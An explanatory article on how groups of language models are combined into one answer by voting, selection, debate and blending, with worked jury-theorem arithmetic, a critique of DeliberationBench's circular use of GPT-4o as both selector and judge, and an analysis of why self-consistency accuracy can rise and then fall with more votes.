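# When more language models in a group give worse answers: controlled comparisons of voting, selection, debate and blending

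## How several language models produce one answer, and what a fair comparison needs

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance from a range of likely ones. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and models from different companies often make mistakes on different questions. Researchers and software firms try to use this variation by putting a question to several models, or to one model several times, and reducing the replies to a single answer. They hope for the benefits people have seen in human juries and committees. Some groups beat every model in them, while others score below their own best model. Published papers disagree partly because they compare the group with different things.

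A member is one language model, or one copy of a model, taking part in a group. A protocol is the set of rules by which members answer, see one another's work and arrive at one final answer. Most papers call members "agents" and the group a "multi-agent system". Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, many of them small, so their scores are no guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The difference in score between two protocols run on the same models may carry over better to newer models, but that also needs testing.

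### Five drafts, four ways to finish

Suppose a shop cuts a price of 80 euros by a quarter and then raises the reduced price by a quarter. The correct final price is 75 euros. Five models answer separately. Two write 75 and show the steps, and three write 80, treating the two changes as if they cancel out.

Voting returns the most frequent answer among members who answered separately. In this example, that answer is 80, which is wrong. A short program counts the answers without any model reading them, so voting suits answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. When all the answers are samples from one model, the procedure is called self-consistency.

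In selection, a judge, usually another model, picks one of the five drafts and returns it unchanged. A competent judge can pick 75 even though only two members gave that answer, but a weaker one may pick whichever draft answering 80 reads best. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) uses selection as its baseline, with OpenAI's GPT-4o picking among drafts from five cheaper models released in 2024 and early 2025.

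In blending, a model also reads all the drafts but writes a new answer from them. The new answer may combine the steps of one draft with the wording of another, and it may include a figure that no draft contained. The best-known version is mixture-of-agents, which *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes as a sequence of layers. Several models write drafts in the first layer, the models in each middle layer read the previous layer's texts and write again, and a single model in the last layer writes the final answer.

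Debate lets members read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, usually with a vote at the end. One of the three members who wrote 80 may follow the steps in another member's draft and switch to 75, which gives the correct answer a majority. Or the two correct members may give in to the other three, leaving the group unanimous but wrong. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines both methods as returning the most frequent answer. Voting counts the first drafts, and debate counts the members' answers after the last round. A vote is therefore a debate with zero rounds, and if both start from the same drafts, any difference in score comes from the discussion.

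### Three things that "more voices" can mean

In a paper on group size, "more agents" can mean more samples from one model, more distinct models, or more rounds of discussion among the same members. All three use more computing, but they affect the answer differently. More samples reduce the effect of random variation in one model's answers but don't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. A different model may not make that mistake, but it may also be weaker overall. Another round of discussion adds no new members, and the existing ones can use it to correct errors or spread them.

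*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied two of these separately, the number of members and the number of discussion rounds before the vote. It used copies of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, on StrategyQA, a test of questions that need several reasoning steps. With three members, accuracy drifted slightly down as rounds increased from one to ten, while with three rounds it drifted slightly up as members increased from one to ten. The trends are weak, since they are straight lines fitted to three runs per setting and accuracy jumped between the ninth and tenth rounds. Because they point in opposite directions, an experiment that raised members and rounds together could have found no change.

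### What a vote can gain

The theoretical case for groups goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the theorem for a choice between two alternatives. The theorem requires that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

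If five voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, so exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and all five with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.683. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 swapped gives 0.317. Voting thus raises accuracy when each voter is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time.

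Most test questions offer more than two answers, which helps the vote. Choi and colleagues prove that, for independent copies of one model, the vote's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, so long as the correct answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is far below one half. With four options, a correct answer drawn 40% of the time and three wrong ones drawn 20% each, five votes with ties broken at random are right about 51% of the time, compared with 32% for the same individual accuracy in a two-way choice. The gain depends on the wrong votes being spread over several answers. When a single mistake, like the 80 euros above, is more common than the correct answer, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely.

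Real groups also break the condition of equal competence. The encyclopedia entry calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better, since a new member may be much worse than the existing ones. For example, if three people vote independently, and two are each right 60% of the time and the third 90% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is eleven points lower than the best voter alone.

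Independence is even harder to satisfy. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of looking at a problem. Language models share much of their training text, and copies of one model differ only through random sampling. In the extreme case, where five voters with 60% accuracy always fail on the same questions, the majority is also right 60% of the time, which is no better than one voter alone. How close real models come to that extreme has to be measured.

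### What a controlled comparison has to fix

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) prompted much of the interest in debate among language models. The researchers had three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's chat model of March 2023, debate for two rounds on a hundred grade-school maths problems. Debate scored 85.0%, a majority vote 81.0% and a single answer 77.0%. Each figure has a margin of about four points either way, and debate used at least twice as many model calls as the vote.

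From those three numbers, the gain from debate is either eight points or four, depending on the baseline. Two of the four baselines that matter are the average member, which is the mean score of the models in the group, and the best member, which is the single model with the highest score on the whole test. If three models score 50%, 60% and 85% and their group scores 75%, the group beats the average member by ten points and loses to the best member by ten. A paper that reports only the average would make the group look successful even though the best model scores higher alone.

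Self-consistency is the baseline for any method in which models exchange messages. Without it, gains that repeated sampling alone would have produced are attributed to debate. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined the tables of nine published studies to see how often this happens. The group had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 paired comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared once the single model could also draw several samples. Only about 15 of those 53 leads had been larger than chance would readily explain, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion does not describe the literature at large.

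The at-least-one-correct bound is the score a group would get if it always chose a correct answer when any member had one. For five independent members with 60% accuracy, it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, compared with 68% for a majority vote. Without this bound, a comparison can't distinguish a protocol that discarded correct drafts from one that never received any. The bound can overstate a group's ability on multiple-choice tests, because five members guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer 76% of the time. Selection cannot exceed the bound because it can only return an existing draft. Debate and blending can in principle exceed it, and Du and colleagues report debates that reached the right answer even though every member started with a wrong one.

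Then there is the budget. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, observe that comparisons rarely control for the number of calls, the total cost, retries or the number of samples, so a group may look better merely because it computed more. Wunderlich and colleagues, whose own results favour groups, make a related complaint about the papers that introduced debate and mixture-of-agents: both tested the new method against single-model baselines, with little analysis at equal budgets. But there is more than one budget to equalise. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts six:

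- tokens (the word fragments that models process) spent on hidden reasoning
- all tokens read and written
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent samples
- calls to outside tools such as a program that checks code

No experiment can hold all six equal. Under *PACE*, researchers therefore state which ones they match before they see the results, and the baseline they need depends on their claim. To show that a group gains, they need a baseline that used at least as many resources as the group. To show that it does not gain, it is enough that a baseline scored at least as well without using more resources.

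Counting calls understates what a debate costs, because members have to read one another. Let K members go through T rounds, counting the first drafts as a round, and let r be the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If each member reads only the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r

independent samples. The first term is the number of calls and the second is the reading. With five members, three rounds and r at one half, the sum is 15 + 20 = 35, so a vote at equal token cost should have 35 samples where a careless comparison would give it five. The ratio varies with the length of question and answer: in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own run with Llama 3.1 8B, another small Meta model of 2024, a debate of that shape cost as much as about 22 samples.

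Every protocol should also start from the same drafts, because otherwise one may win just by happening to get better drafts. Choi and colleagues' comparison meets this condition automatically, since their vote counts the answers that the debaters gave before the debate began.

Repeated runs guard against another kind of luck, which can have a large effect. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, a hundred simulated customer-service tasks under three set-ups that differed in how the model received warnings about earlier failures. No warnings existed on the first attempt at each task, so the set-ups should have performed alike. Two of them, which sent the model equivalent requests, differed by 10 points in the first run and by 0 in the second. The largest gap between any two set-ups in the first run was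 18 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the second run, the gap between the same two was −3 points. The researchers had set the model's sampling randomness to zero, but the service still does not return identical text every time, and one different sentence from the simulated customer changes the rest of the conversation.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy looked up ten recent multi-agent designs, and seven had reported gains smaller than this noise. This suggests that those gains may be due to noise but doesn't prove it, because the noise differed when they changed the model or the type of task. Results on multiple-choice tests also vary between runs. Kaesberg and colleagues ran every experiment three times, and for some protocols on some tests the standard deviation between runs was around five points. With that much variation, a three-point lead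 in a single run is very weak evidence that one method is better.

### Judges, evaluators and win rates

A model judge is a language model that chooses between answers or scores them. It can be part of a protocol, where it selects the draft that the group returns, or it can be an outside evaluator that decides which protocol did better. When two protocols both use a judge, the judges need to be equally strong. Otherwise, differences caused by the judges will be attributed to the protocols. If the judge is stronger than every member of the group, the comparison should also include the judge answering the questions alone.

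Model judges make systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that they are sensitive to the wording of the instructions and to an answer's position, and that most evaluation pipelines either treat their verdicts as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends some inexpensive safeguards. Evaluators can show each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and record a tie or ask a human to decide if the verdict changes. They can also correct for length, since judges tend to reward long answers, and give the judge a reference answer so that it doesn't grade on plausibility alone.

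Other precautions help little if the same model selects the answer and evaluates it, as GPT-4o does in *DeliberationBench*. The evaluator then tends to approve what it has already picked, which makes selection look better than it is. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a closely related problem, circular judgment, in which one model writes a text and then scores it. This can happen unintentionally when the writer and the scorer share an underlying model or merely have similar prompts. *DoGMaTiQ* found that using a judge from a different model family, together with scoring tied to source documents, protected its own method from this problem.

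Evaluators of this kind usually produce a win rate, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a system's answer matches a known key, while a win rate is the share on which a judge prefers its answer to an opponent's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares every system with the same fixed opponent and defines the win rate as the average score per question, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two protocols answer the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, but one always gives clearer explanations and the judge always prefers it for that reason, both have 80% accuracy, yet one has a 100% win rate against the other. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so the same system can score 70% against a weak one and 30% against a strong one with no change in its accuracy.

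A raw win rate from a model judge can be wrong even as a measure of preference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, judge pairs of answers for which people had already recorded their preferences. Win rates computed directly from the model's verdicts were biased and sometimes put the competing systems in the wrong order. A correction based on a small set of human labels brought the ranking closer to the human one.

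## DeliberationBench: three deliberation protocols against direct selection by a judge

Kaushal and Singh's *DeliberationBench* reports a very lopsided result against discussion among language models. They put 270 questions to five cheaper models from 2024 and early 2025, then compared four ways of getting from a pool of drafts to one answer. In the baseline, which they call "best single", GPT-4o reads the drafts and picks one. The other three are deliberation protocols. Blind ranking puts the drafts in order without revealing which model wrote which, rubric scoring marks them against a list of criteria, and in the third protocol defenders argue for the drafts in a debate. They ran the whole test with three random seeds, the starting values that fix a program's chance choices, which makes 810 evaluations. (The benchmark shares its name with an unrelated one by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx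 (2026), which concerns the influence of language models on their users' opinions.)

The baseline had a win rate of 82.5% (±3.3 points). The strongest deliberation protocol reached 13.8% (±2.6 points), and the other two reached 3.2% and 0.6%. Kaushal and Singh report a sixfold gap and put the extra computation for deliberation at 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline. They conclude that this challenges the assumption that more complex systems of models give better answers.

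The gap is too large to be explained by chance. The three runs of each question are not independent, but even with only 270 observations, the margin of error on 82.5% would be about 4.5 points. The doubts are about what the win rate measures. Repeating the test with new seeds averages out luck in the drafts, but the same models choose and score in every run.

### Four win rates that add up to 100%

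The paper describes its evaluation as a pairwise comparison. If all four methods met each other in pairs, each contest would produce one win, so the four win rates would average 50% and add up to 200%. The published figures add up to 100.1%, which is 100% with rounding. This is consistent with a judge picking one winner from four answers. A method no better or worse than the rest would then win 25% of the time, so 13.8% is a little over half the average, whereas it would be just over a quarter of the average in a pairwise contest.

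If the judge ranks answers consistently, the answer it puts first would also beat each of the others in a pairwise comparison. The baseline would therefore still beat the strongest protocol in at least 82.5% of runs and lose to it in at least 13.8%, which leaves under 4% of runs in doubt. The four-way format hides much more about the two weakest protocols, because a method that came second in every run would have a win rate of zero, as would one that always came last. We can infer almost nothing from the difference between 3.2% and 0.6% about which of those two gives better answers.

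A win rate also doesn't measure how many answers were correct. Kaushal and Singh had reference answers for their questions but did not report how often each method matched them. Those match rates would have shown whether deliberation produced wrong answers or only answers that GPT-4o judged worse.

Some comparisons will be ties, because several of the methods choose from the same small pool and two of them will sometimes return the same draft. Two methods picking at random from five drafts would pick the same one 20% of the time, and two competent methods should do so more often because both are designed to select the best draft. A judge has no good reason to prefer one of two identical texts, so the evaluation has to split the win, discard it or use some rule to give it to one method.

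The published figures suggest that the rule for crediting identical answers mattered. At least one of the two protocols based on ranking or scoring had a win rate of 3.2% or less. If that protocol returned its top draft unchanged, and methods with identical answers shared the win equally, then even a random choice among the five drafts should have done better, because it would sometimes match GPT-4o's choice. So either the protocol chose worse than at random, or it got no credit for choosing the same draft as the baseline, or its final text was no longer one of the drafts. The first would be a striking finding about deliberation, the second would reflect how wins were counted, and the third would mean that the test compared rewriting with selection.

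### The "single" in the baseline is a group of five and a judge

Despite its name, the "best single" baseline selects from a mixed group of models, using five calls for the drafts and a sixth for the judge. *DeliberationBench* therefore compares four group methods with one another and contains no evidence that one model answering alone does as well as any of them.

Scores for the best member alone and for GPT-4o answering the questions itself would have supplied that evidence. GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship in 2024 and the five members were cheaper models, so it may have been able to answer many of the questions without the drafts. In that case, selection would mean picking the draft that matched GPT-4o's own answer, and the group would contribute little beyond the wording. For example, if GPT-4o scored 80% alone and its selections also scored 80%, the five drafts would not have improved the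 score.

A judge can know many of the answers before it reads any argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models could choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments before seeing any argument. GPT-4o chose correctly 86.4% of the time. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so this figure should not be applied to *DeliberationBench*, but a judge with that much prior knowledge does more than compare drafts.

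### GPT-4o picks the draft, then scores its own pick

The more serious problem is that GPT-4o is both the baseline's selector and the evaluator, which alone could give the baseline an advantage. Suppose that all five drafts on every question are equally good, but GPT-4o always ranks one of them highest because of an arbitrary but fixed preference. As selector, it returns that draft, while three rival methods each return one of the five at random. When GPT-4o then evaluates the four results, the baseline cannot lose, though it can tie with a rival that returned the same draft.

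The probability that all three rivals miss the favourite is 0.8³, or 51%. If methods that return the same winning draft share the win equally, the baseline wins 74% of the time and each rival just under 9%. If every tie goes to the baseline, it wins 100% of the time. Both calculations assume that no method is better than any other, and the measured 82.5% lies between their results.

Real judges are less consistent than this example assumes. Their verdicts can change with the order of the answers, and GPT-4o's preferences must overlap with those of the smaller model in its family. Some drafts really are wrong, and a good selector should avoid them. The example shows only that circularity alone could produce a win rate of about 80%, so the size of the gap is not evidence against that explanation.

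Good evidence shows that model judges have stable preferences of their own. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 model judges to choose between the two answers in 50,013 pairs, and separately to compare the same answers on 87 qualities such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. From these data they estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from separate halves of the data (reliability between 0.91 and 0.99), but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, put more weight on empathy than on correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the individual qualities, so they mostly saw the same differences between the answers but ranked their importance differently. A model that both selects an answer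 and evaluates the result therefore applies the same priorities both times.

The closest measured parallel comes from search engines, which also have to put the best of several texts first. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, took the 60 best systems from a 2024 search competition and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. They then scored the re-sorted results twice, once with grades from human assessors and once with Umbrela's own. Re-sorting improved the results by the human grades. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades and only between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human grades. The two sets of grades differed on which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs before the re-sorting and 18% afterwards, and the disagreement was worse among the top systems,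 where it matters most.

In *DeliberationBench*, selection by a capable model may well have improved the answers, as re-sorting did for the search systems. But the same model's score is a poor guide to how much they improved, or to whether the selected answer is better than one chosen by a different method.

Would another judge have solved the problem? Only partly, to go by Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, sort the search results for 43 queries, and compared its order with a reference order built from human relevance grades. Human graders gave Gemini's order 0.747 and the reference 0.892. When Gemini 1.5 Flash did the grading, its own order got 0.961 and the reference 0.876, so the ranking of the two was reversed. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, grading the same two lists, gave 0.947 and 0.864. Replacing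 the judge with a different model from the same family thus removed very little of the advantage. (The human side of this comparison has a circle of its own, since people's grades defined the reference order and then scored it. What the numbers prove is that models and people apply different standards.)

Balog and colleagues also tested for a preference for machine-written text and found none. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade documents as more relevant when Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten them. In *DeliberationBench*, GPT-4o did not write the drafts it picked, so it could not have favoured its own prose. That does not rule out bias, because the advantage in the search experiment came from sharing a standard of what is good.

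### What the second judge adds

Kaushal and Singh used two model judges, which agreed on 68.4% of verdicts. For comparison, Cao and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with each other on 74.0% of their choices on average. But those judges were choosing between two answers, so random choices would match half the time. If the verdicts in *DeliberationBench* were choices among four options, random choices would match only a quarter of the time, and 68.4% would be stronger agreement than the comparison suggests.

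The agreement between the judges looks even weaker once we account for how often the baseline wins. If two judges each picked the four methods with frequencies of 82.5%, 13.8%, 3.2% and 0.6%, independently and without regard to the question, they would agree 70% of the time (0.825² + 0.138² + 0.032² + 0.006²). The observed figure is slightly lower. The judges may therefore have shared only a general preference for the baseline, and their agreement is no evidence that they could identify the questions on which deliberation had done better.

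The judges' 68.4% agreement is also the best evidence in the baseline's favour. Suppose GPT-4o chose the baseline in 82.5% of runs and the other judge looked at the same runs. The two can have agreed on some other method in at most 17.5% of runs, so they must have agreed on the baseline in at least 50.9%. The second judge therefore also preferred GPT-4o's pick at least about half the time, twice the 25% expected if its preferences were unrelated to GPT-4o's. Pure circularity, as in the artificial example, would not lead us to expect this. Either the picks were better or the two judges shared some preferences, and the results from search make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

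### The selectors were not equally strong

Blind ranking and rubric scoring used GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, while the baseline used GPT-4o itself. The two protocols therefore differed from the baseline in both the selection procedure and the strength of the judge.

It is hard to say how much weaker GPT-4o-mini is as a selector. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Every judge saw each pair in both orders and scored nothing for a pair if its choice changed with the order. GPT-4o-mini got 50.0% and GPT-4o only slightly more. Tan and colleagues describe this as barely better than guessing, which slightly understates the models' performance, since a judge that chose at random each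 time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs. The test also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because all the answers are its own, to questions it got right in some attempts and wrong in others.

So *JudgeBench* doesn't settle how far apart the two selectors are. It is more informative about *DeliberationBench*'s evaluation, which measured success by GPT-4o's preference. On hard questions with a definite answer, that preference was a weak substitute for checking the answer.

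Rubric scoring may also have a disadvantage unrelated to deliberation, because a model that scores drafts one at a time gives many of them the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 (August 2025 version) scored four answers to each of 5,000 user requests from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same request received identical scores in 67% of comparisons. Ties were more likely because two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. Picking the top-scored answer, with ties broken at random, found the best one only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking blindly.

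Landesberg also expresses the loss as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the selector achieves. If a random draft has an average quality of 0.60, the best draft 0.80 and the selected draft 0.65, recovery is 25%. In the four-answer test, GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. On 7,000 separate pairs, when the model scored the two answers one at a time, 59.8% of the pairs tied and recovery was 21.1%. When the same model saw both answers side by side and had to say which was better, ties fell to 3.9% and recovery rose to 61.2%. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, and the gain was less dependable when the model had to choose among four answers. Still, the judge was the same in both conditions, so a scoring protocol can lose to direct selection because its judge scores answers instead of choosing between them.

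### Debate with the judge held constant

Carro and colleagues' experiment avoids two of these problems and resembles the third protocol in *DeliberationBench*, the debate with defenders. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. The same judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and a known answer showed whether each choice was right.

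Measured this way, debate had mixed and mostly modest effects on the larger models. GPT-4o went from 86.4% to 84.8%, a change well within chance. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed significance. Gemini 3 Flash gained three points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost half a point, neither a significant change. The largest change was in a small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

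These figures are percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with win rates. The direct comparison also differs, because the judges here chose between two given statements, while GPT-4o in *DeliberationBench* chose from five drafts. But when GPT-4o served as its own control, reading a debate made no measurable difference to its accuracy. That gives little support to the idea that debate itself explains a drop as large as the one from 82.5 to 13.8 or less. Since the judges all read debates from the same set, the results also show that a debate protocol's score depends heavily on the judge.

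Human participants did better than the models, with their accuracy rising from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. They started below 50% because Carro and colleagues had balanced the group so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Uninformative arguments alone therefore don't explain why debate is useless or harmful to some model judges.

### Tokens and the number of voices

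The claim that deliberation costs 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the baseline does not hold for blind ranking, which used slightly fewer tokens by the benchmark's own counts. The difference in money would be larger, because GPT-4o-mini costs less per token than GPT-4o. Blind ranking was therefore a cheaper method that lost to a more expensive one, which is less surprising than the finding in the paper's summary. The baseline also includes five drafts and a judge to read them, so the cost ratios do not compare the cost of deliberation with the cost of asking one model.

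The experiment can't show when more voices hurt, which is the question in the paper's subtitle, because every group had five members. That would require comparing groups of different sizes under the same protocol, as Carro and colleagues did with panels of three and seven judges. They gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one. The two camps always differed by one judge, which kept accuracy near 50% by design. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote after the debate was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that chance could easily explain.

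The make-up of the panels mattered more than their size. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% after further discussion, a change that may be noise. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, further discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, which is probably a real effect. Forcing panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. These judges had planted beliefs, so the results may not generalise to models that simply answer questions. But discussion among models can evidently help under one rule and hurt under another, even in one laboratory with one set of questions.

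### Separating the selector from the protocol

*DeliberationBench* suggests that when a stronger model is available to read the drafts, it is sensible to try letting it pick one directly before building a ranking, a rubric or a debate. Any such protocol should have to beat direct selection. The result does not support the claims that groups do worse than single models, that deliberation lowers accuracy, or that a sixth member would have made things worse.

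Much of what is missing could come from the existing drafts. The simplest step is to score all four methods against the reference answers, which requires no new model calls for questions whose answers a program can match. The next is to have GPT-4o-mini pick a draft directly and GPT-4o carry out the blind ranking and the rubric scoring, so that both models have done both jobs. Suppose direct selection were then correct 75% of the time with GPT-4o and 68% with GPT-4o-mini, and blind ranking 74% and 67%. From the published comparison, which corresponds to 75% against 67%, a reader would attribute the eight-point gap to the protocol. With all four numbers, the reader could attribute one point to the protocol and seven to the weaker selector.

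When no program can check the answers, the evaluator should be a model that took no part in any protocol. Dietz and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several such models, leaving out any related to the system under test. Models from different companies may still share preferences that people do not, so a sample of human judgments would be needed to check whether the models' ranking of the methods can be trusted. Identical answers should count as ties before any judge sees them, and the published table should list wins, ties and losses for each pair of methods.

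To answer the question in the subtitle, the researchers would also need more drafts. They could collect nine per question and run every protocol on one, three, five and all nine, with the same selector throughout. If they added drafts in the same order each time, the larger groups would contain the smaller ones, so a fall in accuracy could not come from drawing a worse set of models. Repeating this with several orders would help, because otherwise the effect of a weak model that happened to join fourth would look like an effect of group size.

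## More votes from one model: why accuracy can rise and then fall

Self-consistency is the simplest protocol to scale up, because only the number of votes changes. But Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that accuracy can rise with the first few extra votes and then fall as more are added.

They tested the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions: 151 high-school physics questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, 198 expert-written science questions from GPQA Diamond, and 500 claims from the fact-checking set AVeriTeC. They collected 400 answers to each question, then simulated groups of any size by drawing answers from that pool and averaging over 1,000 draws. This produces smooth curves with little compute, but all the curves come from one model at a setting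 with little randomness.

Chen and colleagues compared plain voting with a filtered vote, in which the model rereads each of its answers and labels it correct or wrong. Only the answers labelled correct are counted, unless the model rejects them all, in which case they all count. On the physics questions, plain voting rose and then fell, while filtered voting fell and then rose. On AVeriTeC, both rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. (Filtering needs a second call for every answer, so at the same number of votes it costs about twice as many calls.)

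### Easy and hard questions

Accuracy can rise and then fall because extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. A question is easy for a model if the correct answer is the one it gives most often, and hard if it gives some wrong answer more often. For one AVeriTeC claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote is nearly always correct. For another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a single call is correct about one time in three, but a large vote almost never is.

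With enough votes, accuracy therefore approaches the share of easy questions. Chen and colleagues classed 53% of the MMLU physics questions as easy for GPT-3.5 and the rest as hard, so its accuracy with voting on those questions would settle at about 53%.

The effect of each additional pair of votes has an exact formula when there are only two possible answers. Let q be the probability that one call is right, and K an odd number of votes. Two more votes can change the outcome only if the first K were split as evenly as possible. They turn a narrow loss into a win if both are right, and a narrow win into a loss if both are wrong. The net change in the probability of a correct majority is

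C × [q(1 − q)]^M × (2q − 1), with M = (K + 1)/2,

where C is the number of ways to choose M votes out of K. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, which is Condorcet's theorem applied to one question at a time. The middle factor shrinks as votes accumulate, and it shrinks faster the further q is from one half. Voting therefore settles the clear-cut questions quickly, and the close ones continue to change long afterwards.

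### A test that peaks at five votes

Suppose that 60% of a test's questions are easy and a single call gets them right with probability 0.85. The other 40% are hard and a single call gets them right with probability 0.40. With three votes, the majority is right on an easy question with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939, and on a hard one with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352. Accuracy on the whole test is 0.6 × 0.939 + 0.4 × 0.352 = 0.704. The same sums for other numbers of votes give:

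| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 9 | 0.994 | 0.267 | 0.703 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 |
| no limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

After five votes, adding more can barely raise accuracy on the easy questions but can still lower it a lot on the hard ones. With 21 votes, the group is no more accurate than a single call.

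Accuracy peaks where the gain on easy questions equals the loss on hard ones. If α is the share of easy questions, p₁ the accuracy of one call on them and p₂ its accuracy on hard ones, Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes is

K* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

In the example, the formula gives 2 × ln 5.25 / ln 1.88, or 5.2, so the best choice is the nearest odd number, 5. With ties broken at random, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. The best number of votes depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If one call gets the easy questions right 65% of the time instead of 85%, the formula gives 30 votes instead of 5.

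### When accuracy rises, falls or turns

The same formula shows which shapes the curve can take. Going from K votes to K + 2 raises accuracy on the whole test when A × R^M is greater than 1, where

A = α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) and R = p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂)).

If p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, the easy questions are further from one half than the hard ones. R is then below 1, so A × R^M shrinks with every added pair of votes and the losses eventually exceed the gains. Accuracy rises and then falls if A × R is above 1, and otherwise it never rises. If p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, R is above 1 and the gains eventually exceed the losses. Accuracy then rises throughout if A × R is at least 1, and falls before it rises if A × R is smaller. If p₁ + p₂ is exactly 1, accuracy rises throughout when more than half of the questions are easy and falls throughout when fewer than half are.

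| Easy share | p₁ | p₂ | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | No limit | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.670 | 0.704 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.600 | rises, then falls |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.514 | 0.485 | 0.300 | falls |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.597 | 0.600 | rises |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.393 | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.400 | falls, then rises |

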